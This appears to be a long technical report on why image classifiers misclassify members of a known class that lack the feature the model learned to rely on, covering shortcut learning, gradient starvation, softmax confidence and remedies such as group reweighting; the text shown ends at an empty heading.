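# Why Classifiers Fail on Inputs That Lack Their Class's Distinguishing Pattern

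## Classifiers, distinguishing patterns and inputs that lack them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it by showing it many labeled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Such classifiers sort forms, flag suspicious skin lesions and name the objects in photographs. This report is about a recurring error in which an input belongs to a class on the list but lacks the feature the model learned to use to tell that class from the others, and the model gives it another class's label.

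Handwritten digits are the simplest case. Most people write a 4 with an open top and a 9 with a closed one, but the lower parts of the two digits look much alike. If the upper strokes of a hurried 4 meet, a classifier may label it 9. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined a real 4 that their classifier had labelled 9. It came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They generated a sequence of images leading from the original towards one that the classifier would label 4. About four fifths of the way along, the top of the digit bent upwards, and the classifier's confidence in "4" rose sharply.

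The error also occurs in reverse. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took a digit that their network correctly labelled 4 and searched for the smallest addition of ink that would change the label. Adding a horizontal line changed it to 9. The network classified 99.4% of the MNIST test images correctly, so a weak model does not explain the result. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) reports that a classifier with 98.54% accuracy mistook 4s and 9s for each other, and attributes this to the closed or partly closed upper part that the two digits can share. This explanation is inferred from the error counts and was not tested, but it agrees with the two experiments.

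### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network turns an image into a label through layers of simple units. Each unit, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the arithmetic, multiplies the outputs of the units below it by learned weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Activations in the late layers work as measurements of the input: one may be high when a picture contains a closed loop, another when it contains a vertical stem. These measured properties are the features. (Many real features match nothing that has a name. Loops and stems are a convenience.)

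The last layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. If $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the feature activations, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum plus a bias:

$$l_k = w_{k1}z_1 + w_{k2}z_2 + \dots + b_k$$

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every class on the list, which is why the probabilities always add up to one.

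An invented model with three classes and three features, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), is enough to reproduce the error. Suppose training has produced these weights:

| Class | Stem on the right | Stroke on the left | Stroke across the top | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary 4 has the stem and the left stroke but no top stroke. Its logits are 6 for "4", 3 for "9" and −1 for "7", and softmax gives "4" a probability of 95%. Closing the top changes the logits to 3, 6 and 2, and "9" gets 94%. The stem and left stroke are still there, but they don't affect the choice between "4" and "9" because both classes weight them equally. Subtracting the "9" logit from the "4" logit cancels their terms and leaves $3 - 6t$, where $t$ is the activation for the top stroke. Chowdhury and colleagues rely on the same subtraction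 in real networks, where the boundary between two classes depends only on the differences between their weights and between their biases.

The 94% reflects only how the image's score for "9" compares with its scores for "4" and "7", not how well the image fits the class "9". Subtracting 10 from all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so an input that scores badly for every class can get the same confidence as one that scores well.

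This is called a closed set of classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) writes the quantity that such a network models as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{F})$, the probability of class $y$ for input $x$ *given that* the true class is in the familiar set $\mathcal{F}$. The network computes nothing to check that condition, and it has no output for "none of these". In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) showed a picture of rocks to a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object, and the top-scoring class was "baseball".

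Adding an "other" class is only a partial solution because, as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train it on every possible unknown object. They propose OpenMax, which measures how far an input's scores lie from the average scores of each leading class. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) gives a formula for OpenMax in which each known class keeps a share of its logit according to how plausibly the input belongs to that class, and the remainder goes to an extra "unknown" class. This is the right fix for the rocks, but it suits the closed 4 less well because the correct answer was already among the known classes. "Unknown" would also be wrong there, though in many settings it would be a less harmful mistake than "9".

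### What counts as a distinguishing pattern

The distinguishing pattern of a class is the feature, or set of features, that a trained model uses to separate that class from the others on its list. It depends on the model and the list, and it need not define the class in reality. In the invented model, the open top was decisive only because the list included "9", which the model could confuse with a 4. With "9" removed from the list, the model classifies the closed 4 as a 4 again, with a logit of 3 for "4" against 2 for "7".

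Some distinguishing patterns are connected to the disease, such as the pigment of a skin lesion, which is part of what a dermatologist examines. Others are incidental. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube into the chest, so the tube and the disease often appear together in a hospital's archive of X-rays, and a classifier could use the tube to separate the sick from the healthy. Patients with a collapsed lung who have not yet been treated would lack this pattern.

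In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found an incidental pattern in a widely used set of photographs. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small line of text naming the picture's source. The researchers compared two models with excellent test accuracy. One was an older design built on Fisher vectors, which statistically summarize local image patches. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered this model's score for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its output from "car" to "horse". The other model was a deep neural network, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference to its score. So a horse photograph with its tag removed can be a missing-pattern input for one model and a routine input for another. In some groups of pictures, the Fisher-vector model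 also relied on the horse and rider, or on the wooden hurdles of a riding course.

A *missing-pattern input* is a true member of a known class that lacks the class's distinguishing pattern for a given model. An input can lack this pattern for several reasons.

- **Unusual form.** Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2020), in *Class maps for visualizing classification results*, show zeros whose writers did not quite close the circle. Their classifier labelled these 6.
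- **Occlusion.** The feature exists but something stands in front of it, as when a parked van hides a cyclist's bicycle.
- **Poor capture.** Blur, glare, low resolution or a bad scan removes the feature from the image, though not from the object.
- **A rare subgroup.** Some members of the class share a form that is common among themselves and scarce in the training data.

Raymaekers and colleagues also document the last of these. Their classifier fits a bell-shaped cloud of points to each class instead of using a neural network, but its probabilities likewise sum to one over the known classes. It assigned 306 of 6,742 images of the digit 1 to another class, including 104 to "2". Most of those 104 had a horizontal line at the base, which is a normal way to write a 1 but uncommon in this collection, where most 1s are bare vertical strokes.

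These 1s lack the usual shape, and they also have a base line, as 2s often do. Many real cases similarly combine a missing pattern with a pattern from a rival class. The difference between the two logits does not separate these effects, because lowering the true class's logit changes it in the same way as raising the rival's. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, a 2020 analysis of image classifiers, the error rate on pictures of hogs rose by 35 percentage points, to 68%, when one learned feature was nearly inactive. The error rate on pictures of maillots (a type of swimsuit) rose when a feature was unusually strong. A missing pattern is therefore one of several sources of error, and a wrong label alone does not show which one caused it.

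### Inputs that are easy to confuse with these

A *novel-class input*, such as the rocks classified as a baseball, belongs to no class that the model was trained on. A better classifier could label the closed 4 correctly, but no known class is correct for the rocks. The two kinds of input may be hard to tell apart from the model's scores, however. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that methods which detect novel objects from the logits succeed by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If they are right, such methods will tend to flag the closed 4 for the same reason as the rocks.

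When data is mislabelled, a model's answer may be right even though it counts as an error. Raymaekers and colleagues found a book review labelled negative whose author called the series "the best reading i have ever read". Mislabelling is harder to establish among digits. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) collects MNIST test images that count as errors although, to a human eye, the official label looks like the mistake. Some shapes are ambiguous even to a person. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* gives the example of the lower-case letter l and the numeral 1, which are identical in many fonts and can be told apart only by context. A 4 may also be closed so completely that its shape doesn't settle the label. A person can't correct the model by looking at such an image, but can do so when the evidence is still visible and the model gives it too little weight.

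An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. Bendale and Boult show a hammerhead shark that a network labels "scuba diver" after almost invisible pixel changes. A human viewer sees nothing missing from the shark. The closed 4 is different because careless handwriting can produce it without anyone intending to cause an error.

*Missing table entries* are the last related problem, and their name makes them easy to confuse with missing patterns. A patient's record, for example, may have no value for a blood test that nobody ordered. *Combined Classifiers for Invariant Face Recognition* (2016) notes that filling such a gap with zero, or with the average from the training data, is provably not optimal. But the gap is visible, so the system can treat it as one. An image of a closed 4 has values for all 784 pixels, and nothing in the data marks where the opening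 should have been.

### Three questions

A real model learns its weights in training, unlike the invented model, whose weights were stipulated. To explain the error, we first need to know why training makes a real model rely so heavily on one feature when the image contains others, and what the model outputs when that feature is missing.

The usual tool for checking whether a missing feature caused a wrong label is the relevance map, which divides a model's score among the parts of the input and displays the shares as a heatmap. This is difficult because the map is drawn over what the image contains, while the cause is something it lacks. Digits are a favourable case, since the opening in a 4 occupies a definite patch of blank pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) reports that this patch received strong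 positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9". A missing tube or patch of pigment may have no such obvious location.

The third question is whether rejection guards against the harm. Rejection means withholding the model's prediction when some score suggests it is unreliable. Deferral means passing the decision on that input to a person or another system. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes the use of both in a project to transcribe 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes. The project sent every image with a confidence below 0.65 to human checkers, an estimated 68,000 images or 2.93% of the total. The project estimated that the model had misread 56% of these and read the rest correctly. But a confidence threshold can only catch errors made with low confidence, so this one would miss the closed 4 that the invented model classified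 as a 9 with 94% confidence.

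## Why training leaves a classifier dependent on a few features

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. For a choice between two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the usual loss on one example is the logistic loss:

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)$$

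The quantity $m$ is the margin. It is positive when the model has the right answer, and the model's probability for the correct class, $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, rises with it. Differentiating the loss gives the change that one example makes to the weight $w_j$, apart from a constant step size:

$$(1-p)\,y\,x_j$$

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes this expression as the prediction error scaled by the features that led to the prediction. All the features in an example share the same error term, $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.006 at $p = 0.994$. Once one feature has brought $p$ close to 1, the weights on the example's other features almost stop changing, however well those features predict the class.

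### Two features that both predict the label

Suppose a model has two input features, $x_1 = 2y$ and $x_2 = 0.5y$, either of which is enough to classify every training example correctly. Since $y x_1$ is always 2 and $y x_2$ is always 0.5, every update is a multiple of (2, 0.5), and weights that start at zero keep that proportion throughout training. A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its value, so the ratio of the two contributions is $2 \times 2$ to $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 16 to 1.

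When the weights reach 2.4 and 0.6, the contributions are 4.8 and 0.3, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.994. For an example with $x_1 = 0$, the margin falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.574. A bias of 0.4 towards the other class then makes the answer wrong, though it would hardly affect an ordinary example.

The second feature is strong enough to learn. With a step size of 0.1, the model reaches a probability of 0.994 in about 400 steps on the original data, and in about 6,700 steps from $x_2$ alone if $x_1$ is removed from the data. With $x_1$ present, $w_2$ would have to grow from 0.6 to 10.2 before $x_2$ alone could produce that probability. As $w_2$ grew, the margin on the training examples would rise to near 87, and the updates would become so small that reaching 10.2 would take around $10^{38}$ steps.

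This arithmetic is the same whether $x_1$ is an accident of the data, such as a source tag on a photograph of a horse, or a real property of the class, such as the open top of a 4.

### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in the other positions. It had learned location, although shape would have fitted the training data equally well, as would the number of white pixels, since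 the moons were smaller. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, so the architecture also influences which feature a network learns.

A related bias concerns how complex a feature is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it, with one straight cut being the simplest. They built data in which simple and complex features both predicted the label, then shuffled one feature at a time across examples to test which ones a trained network used.

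One dataset stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every image in the first class had a zero above a car, and every image in the second had a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits across images completely scrambled the networks' output scores, while shuffling the photographs left them essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four architectures classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. On synthetic data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network used only the simple one.

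The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature until it could support only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could support 100%. The networks reached about 95%. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and classified everything correctly. Shah and colleagues also found that neither combining several independently trained networks nor training on adversarial inputs got the networks to use the complex features.

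### Gradient starvation and a rival explanation

The idea that learning one feature slows the learning of others is older than these experiments. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation and tested it on photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, and a network trained on these pictures classified altered test pictures with 100% accuracy. On unaltered pictures its accuracy was 43.2%, slightly worse than chance. The researchers attributed this to frequency, because brightness marked every picture while whiskers and ears varied. But brightness is also a very simple feature, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

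The main theorem of *Gradient Starvation* (2020) covers very wide networks trained on two classes, with a pair of features that overlap across examples. It shows that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to classify points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network no longer used the vertical direction, and longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this.

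Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, dispute that this is the whole cause. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and 298 dimensions of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a training loss of around $10^{-9}$. On new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%.

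So the model had fitted the hundred or so examples in which the shortcut pointed the wrong way by memorising their random noise, without learning the reliable feature. Puli and colleagues explain this by where training ends up rather than how fast it gets there. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent with this loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A large feature needs only a small weight. Memorising a few exceptions also needs only small weights if there is enough noise to tell them apart. They prove that under these conditions the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature.

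They add that simplicity bias cannot explain the result, because both features in their model are equally simple, and that the model violates an assumption of the gradient starvation theorem. The disagreement does not matter for the two-feature model above, because its max-margin weights are also in the ratio 2 to 0.5. It does matter for rare examples, which a network may eventually fit without learning anything that generalizes to new ones.

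### Why rare forms of a class fare worst

Training minimises the average loss, and a small subgroup contributes little to it. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test hair-colour classifiers, has 162,000 training images, of which 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. A model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy. In *Gradient Starvation*, an ordinary network correctly classified 94.61% of all test images but only 40.35% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

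The 2018 work on learning dynamics gives a bound for a simplified network. Suppose every member of a class has feature A and a fraction $\lambda$ also has feature B, and neither appears outside the class. Training stops when the model gives every member of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. An input with only feature B then gets a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}$$

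If 10% of the class has feature B and the model is 99.99% confident on the others, its confidence from feature B alone can be at most 72%, even though B is perfect evidence for the class. If 1% has it, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance.

The two-feature model shows the same effect when 1% of the training examples lack $x_1$. When the typical examples reach a probability of 0.994, after 400 steps, the atypical ones have risen only from 0.574 to about 0.58. The atypical examples eventually reach 0.994 too, because $x_2$ is the only way to classify them and their errors keep producing updates, but this takes about 670,000 steps. An engineer who stops training when average accuracy levels off will stop long before that.

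The usual tests of shortcut learning also include few examples that break the misleading correlation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses four image datasets and attributes the correlation in all four to highly unequal group sizes. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so waterbirds over land are rare.

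### Do larger and pretrained models behave differently?

Much of this evidence comes from small networks or from images that researchers had altered. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, so they had to use partly artificial data in which the features were obvious. Morwani and colleagues supply a definition, but their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer.

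Recent reviews suggest that the bias extends to larger models. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work finding that transformers, the design behind current language models, are more biased towards simple functions than LSTMs, an older design for sequences. It also cites evidence that large pretrained models tend to rely on shortcuts in simple reasoning tasks. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), larger networks often learn simple solutions even though they are capable of complex ones, which can help prevent overfitting. The theory now also covers boundaries that are not straight. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task whose true label depends on two inputs jointly, with a shortcut available in a third.

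Gradient descent may not be the only cause of this dependence. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks with random, untrained weights already favour simple functions because of their activation functions. If so, changing the loss would address only part of the problem.

The evidence is more mixed for CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) refers to earlier work in which CLIP's attention tended to focus on regions that merely correlate with the label. But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark of animal photographs on which CLIP's errors had been attributed mainly to backgrounds, and traced them to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar species or objects. An unusual viewpoint can hide a distinguishing pattern,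 so this finding doesn't rule out that CLIP fails when the pattern is missing. But it does make a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds weak evidence that the model was using the background. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adds that earlier measures of simplicity bias had not been validated on large models, and finds that some tasks benefit from more of the bias than others.

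Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their older horse classifier with a pretrained deep network. The deep network ignored the source tag, but despite its pretraining it used the padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The software added this padding to make the images square, and on aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they inspected the relevance maps by hand.

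None of these works shows that scale removes the bias. The extent of the harm it causes is far less certain for ordinary photographs than for digits with a planted cue.

### Which training remedies work

The most direct remedy is to hide the dominant feature during training, which works well when someone knows what to hide. *Gradient Starvation* trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training set and 80% in another, but in only 10% of test images. An ordinary network trained on the coloured images scored 23.7% on the test. The same network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75%, which was set by deliberate errors in the labels.

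A feature is harder to hide when it is part of the object, as the shape of a 4 is, and hiding it may remove useful evidence. Hiding a feature also requires finding it first. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) proposes a final layer that uses only a few of the network's features, which makes the classifier's dependence on particular features easier to inspect.

Another approach gives rare groups more weight. In the two-feature model, making the 1% of atypical examples count for half the loss reduces the training they need from about 670,000 steps to about 13,000. On CelebA, Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 87.78% but lowered average accuracy by about three points. It also requires a group label for every training image.

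Puli and colleagues compared methods designed to work without those labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples that a first model seems to misclassify. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains the network to represent members of a class similarly even when their shortcut features seem to differ. Spectral decoupling, which *Gradient Starvation* introduced, penalizes large logits so that the network doesn't keep growing more confident through one feature on examples it already classifies confidently. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. For the first figure in each cell, the researchers chose training settings using validation examples with known groups; for the second, they used only class labels.

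| Method | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Without group labels, JTT did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, and CNC did worse on Waterbirds. These are averages over only two runs, and some varied by several points. Ordinary training reached 72.8% on CelebA here, compared with 40.35% in *Gradient Starvation*. Puli and colleagues found that adjusting just the learning rate and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) could change this figure by more than 20 points, so part of the large gain first reported for spectral decoupling probably came from comparing it with poorly tuned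 ordinary training.

Reweighting also has a theoretical limit. For linear models on separable data, it changes how fast training approaches the max-margin solution but not the solution itself. This does no harm in the two-feature model, because the solution relies on $x_2$. In a model with enough noise to memorise, training loss on the rare examples can end up near zero while the classifier still fails on new examples like them. Discarding some of the common examples does change the solution, but it leaves less data and increases the risk of overfitting.

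Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4%, though the researchers tuned every method with access to the test data. The network still learned colour, since on blank images with only a colour it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape and was less confident in colour, so it usually classified by shape. This is close to what a network must do to classify an input that lacks its class's distinguishing pattern. However, the method depends on training examples in which the features disagree. If every example contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same proportion, as in the two-feature model, the penalty shrinks both contributions together and leaves their ratio at 16 to 1.

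This is the main argument for adding atypical examples, such as 4s with closed tops, to the training data. Adding more data of the same kind is much less promising. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows, because the larger dataset usually has the same regularities. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more qualified account. It treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description needed for the data that the rule leaves unexplained. More data can lead a model to abandon a trivial shortcut, because the exceptions to be described accumulate, but it can also lead the model to learn complex cues that are no more reliable. The paper's experiments on partly artificial data followed this pattern.

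None of these experiments added atypical examples to an otherwise fixed training set, so the argument for adding them relies on the mechanism and on indirect results. The CelebA result is encouraging because Group DRO improved on ordinary training by making better use of the same 1,387 pictures of blond men. The model trained with Group DRO still misclassified about one in eight members of its worst group.

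## What a classifier outputs when the expected features are missing

A network that depends on one feature still outputs a probability for every class when that feature is missing. The highest probability may be low enough to look doubtful or as high as for a typical example, depending on the input's other features and the network's biases. Even a model with two classes and three features can produce both outcomes.

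### A cyclist behind a van

Suppose a classifier labels pictures of road users as cyclists (class A) or pedestrians (class B). Three activations reach its last layer: $a$ is high when a bicycle is visible, $b$ when walking legs are visible, and $s$ when there is a human figure, which both classes share. With invented weights, the logits are

$$l_A = 3a - 3b + s$$

$$l_B = -3a + 3b + s + 0.5$$

Now a parked van hides the bicycle. One picture shows only the rider's upper body above the van. In another, the rider has also put a foot down, and the leg visible past the bumper looks somewhat like a walking leg.

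| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | Logit A | Logit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | cyclist, 99.6% |
| Bicycle hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | pedestrian, 62% |
| Bicycle hidden, leg showing | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | 3.3 | pedestrian, 98.4% |

Hiding the bicycle lowers the "cyclist" logit by three points and raises the "pedestrian" logit by three, because a visible bicycle counts against "pedestrian". The "cyclist" logit minus the "pedestrian" logit is $6a - 6b - 0.5$, so when $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the biases alone determine the result. "Pedestrian" is this model's default class, the one it outputs when the input has little evidence for any class. A picture of an empty road, with all three activations at zero, gets the same 62% probability for "pedestrian".

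A pedestrian whose legs are hidden also produces the activations (0, 0, 1), and the default is correct for that person. Because the activations are identical, the model's bias of 0.5 gives both people the same output, even though it is wrong for the other person.

The classifier can make this confident error even when the input only partly resembles the other class. When the bicycle is hidden, a $b$ of 0.28 is enough to raise "pedestrian" to 90%.

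### Why the activations shrink

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes a deep network as a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish its classes. A convolutional unit compares a small patch of the layer below with a learned pattern of weights, and its output is highest when the two match. An input without the distinguishing features matches few of these patterns, so its activations in the later layers tend to be low. If some of the features are present, they rarely occur in the combinations found in training.

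Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $k$ separates these two effects:

$$l_k = \lVert z \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of the activation vector (the list of activations treated as an arrow in space), $\lVert w_k \rVert$ is the length of the class's weight vector, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two. A shorter activation vector scales down all the logits together, which brings the probabilities closer to one another. Without its bias, the cyclist model would give a typical cyclist a probability of 99.8%, and halving the activations would reduce that to 95%. The term $\cos\theta_k$ measures how well the mixture of active features fits the class.

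For a typical cyclist, the activation vector has a length of 1.41 and a cosine of 0.65 with the weights for "cyclist". Hiding the bicycle reduces the length to 1 and the highest cosine with any class to 0.23. If the leg is visible while the bicycle is hidden, the length rises only to 1.17, but the cosine with "pedestrian" is 0.55, almost as high as the typical cyclist's cosine with "cyclist".

In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the length and the best cosine tended to be lower for images from unfamiliar datasets. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the six known classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images from the four novel classes activated about 6. The difference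 held at every threshold except the very lowest. When they projected the activations onto a plane, the known classes formed six clusters around the outside and most novel images lay in the middle. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a way to detect novel inputs, also describes the activations of such inputs as weaker and more uniform.

### Which missing features lower the logit

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis proposes that logits can help detect novel objects because they fall when familiar features are absent. A low activation count does not establish this, since the missing activations could belong to the background. The researchers therefore needed to know which features depended on the object itself.

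The researchers used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that come with an outline of each object. They treated eight classes, including bicycles, dogs and trains, as known, and seven, including cars, cats and sofas, as novel. Because few photographs contained a single suitable object, they added about 295,000 training images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. They then copied each test photograph and heavily blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. The test misses features that respond only to the object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline in place.

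The researchers sorted the features for each class by the average effect of blurring and by the sign of the feature's weight:

| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring lowers the activation | positive presence | negative presence |
| Blurring raises the activation | positive absence | negative absence |

In the cyclist model, the bicycle feature is a positive presence feature for "cyclist". A negative absence feature is inactive when the object is visible and becomes active when the object disappears, which lowers the logit for the class. Losing the object therefore lowers the logit through both of these types and raises it through the other two, negative presence and positive absence.

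For each novel image, the researchers compared every feature's contribution to the winning logit (its weight times its activation) with its average contribution in known images of the winning class. In the image with the lowest winning logit, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232, negative absence features by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130, and positive absence features by 0.050. Positive presence features account for 83% of the combined drop.

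That image is an extreme case, but the pattern was similar across all 857 novel images. Positive presence features, which are features of the object that normally support the class, accounted for virtually all the variation in the winning logit. Features that count against the class contributed very little to the drop in that logit.

When a feature is missing, the logits of the other classes change too. Dietterich and Guyer note that in their network each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes, a result of small starting weights and a penalty on large ones. A feature that raises one class's logit must therefore lower others, and those rise when the feature disappears, as the "pedestrian" logit did when the van hid the bicycle. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a CLIP model, where novel images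 had a lower top logit than familiar ones and higher logits for the remaining classes. CLIP scores an image by how well it matches text, so the cause there may differ.

### Reversion to a constant output

If the activations keep shrinking, the biases make up more and more of the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, asked what the output then approaches. Their answer is the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

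$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

When the expected features are missing, an ordinary classifier outputs the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it outputs 10% for each. A network that predicts a number and minimizes squared error outputs the average of the training values.

Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. These included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure the difference, they trained a simple second model to tell the test data from the training data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the original model's average output tended to be to the optimal constant solution.

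They also traced the change through networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs:

- In the later layers, the weighted activations became smaller as rotation or noise increased, and the loss grew from layer to layer.
- A smaller share of each activation vector lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly. The rest had little effect on the output.
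- When the researchers set the activations near the end of the network to zero and computed the output from the remaining biases, it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

A larger network trained on ImageNet also showed the shrinkage and loss of alignment. Smaller networks showed a similar pattern with and without normalization layers, which rescale activations.

Their theory connects this behaviour to the max-margin solution described earlier. In a simplified deep network with two classes, keeping the weights small while fitting every example pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction. Later layers shrink activations outside that direction to almost nothing, so the network has little other information to use when the expected features are missing.

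Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. Adversarial digits moved the output away from the constant and produced larger activations than ordinary digits, possibly because the attack aligns the input with the network's weights. The second exception occurred in a model that estimates age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the face moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding impulse noise increased the activations and raised the estimated age. The researchers suggest that the model used uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. If so, the noise added a pattern that the model associated with old age, as the visible leg did with walking.

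Networks that predict unbounded numbers can behave differently. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the outputs of standard networks can "explode" outside the range of their training data, and that a single layer-normalization step keeps them bounded. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) therefore limits its claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, and accepts Kang and colleagues' finding for high-dimensional inputs. A classifier with bounded probabilities can still be overconfident. Pearce and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network, multiplying an input by a large enough number can produce a prediction with arbitrarily high confidence. Real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely because their pixel values have a maximum.

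### When the default is itself confident

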